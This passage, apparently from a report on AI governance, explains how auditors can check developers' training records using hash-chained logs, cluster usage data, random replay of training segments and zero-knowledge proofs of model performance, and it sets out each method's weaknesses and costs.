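A complete and well-organised record can still be false. The cheapest protection is against later editing. A *cryptographic hash* turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. A developer can link the entries $e_1, e_2, \dots$ of a log by including the previous hash in each new one:

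$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

If the developer sends the latest hash to an auditor every day, changing an old entry would change every hash after it, and these would no longer match the auditor's copies. The hashes take very little computation and reveal nothing about long entries. But a short entry such as a penalty weight has few plausible values, so a competitor could hash each of them and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it prevents this.

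The developer should deposit a hash of the search space and the selection rule before the first trial. If it also deposits each configuration before that configuration's trial starts, a failed trial leaves an entry without a result, which the auditor can ask about.

But a hash cannot show that an entry was true when the developer wrote it. A developer could search in secret, choose the best settings, and then record a cleaner second search that reaches the same result. Usage records from the computing cluster would make this harder to hide. If the log accounts for 1,200 GPU-hours but the team's processors were busy for 5,000, the developer would need to explain the other 3,800.

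To check the results themselves, an auditor can repeat part of the work. If a share $f$ of the entries is false and the auditor repeats $k$ entries chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is about

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

If one entry in ten were false, 20 random checks would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If one in a thousand were false, the chance would be only 2 per cent. Spot checks can therefore catch widespread fabrication but will probably miss a single altered result, so the auditor should always repeat the trials that decided the outcome, which is practical for small proxy runs.

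For a final run, an auditor can repeat short segments. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, describes a log for this purpose. It contains saved versions of the model, the data used between them, signatures of that data, and the hyperparameters. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the test that each segment must pass:

$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\ g(\theta_i, x_i)\big) \le \epsilon$$

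The auditor, who could be a regulator, starts from the saved parameters $\theta_i$ and applies the training procedure $g$ to the logged data $x_i$. The result must lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the next saved parameters. This can expose a misreported learning rate, since doubling the rate would move the parameters about twice as far in a step.

The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for rounding differences between processors, but it is also a weak point, because false records pass if it is too loose and honest ones fail if it is too tight. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different sets of parameters can fall within the same tolerance. Researchers have demonstrated forged training records, so a log that passes is evidence of how a model was trained but does not prove it. Gensyn's bit-for-bit method would allow a tolerance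 of zero.

Such checks also require a lot of storage and computing time at full scale. A saved copy of a model with 100 billion parameters, including AdamW's two running averages, takes up 1.2 terabytes at 4 bytes per number, so a thousand copies take up 1.2 petabytes. If the run lasted 90 days, repeating one of the thousand segments would occupy the whole cluster for about two hours, and 20 checks would take 43 hours, or 2 per cent of the run. The auditor also needs access to the model's parameters and training data, so only assessors whom the developer admits can do the work.

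Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove this limit, because they let a developer prove the result of a calculation without revealing the private numbers used in it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it produced one answer, because training is long, often random and far more complex. It describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to its data and model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then ask questions about the data or the model.

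The obstacle is the time needed to compute such proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of the image classifier VGG-11. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years, and VGG-11 is far smaller than a frontier model.

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving how the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The auditor first specifies what to measure, and the developer commits to the model's parameters with a kind of hash. The auditor reveals the test texts only after this, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves the score. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking them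 took less than half a second. These times cover only the main operations on texts of 512 tokens, not a complete proof. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its parameters rounded to integer form, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

This would help with one weakness in the worked audit, because the developer could not have chosen B on tests that did not yet exist. The method suits measures that an auditor can compute directly from the model's predictions, such as how likely the model is to refuse a set of harmful requests. Violations by an agent that works for an hour with outside tools would be much harder to express in this form. The method also leaves out the history of the choice, so the proof would look the same whether the developer had picked B by a dated rule or after 50 unrecorded trials.
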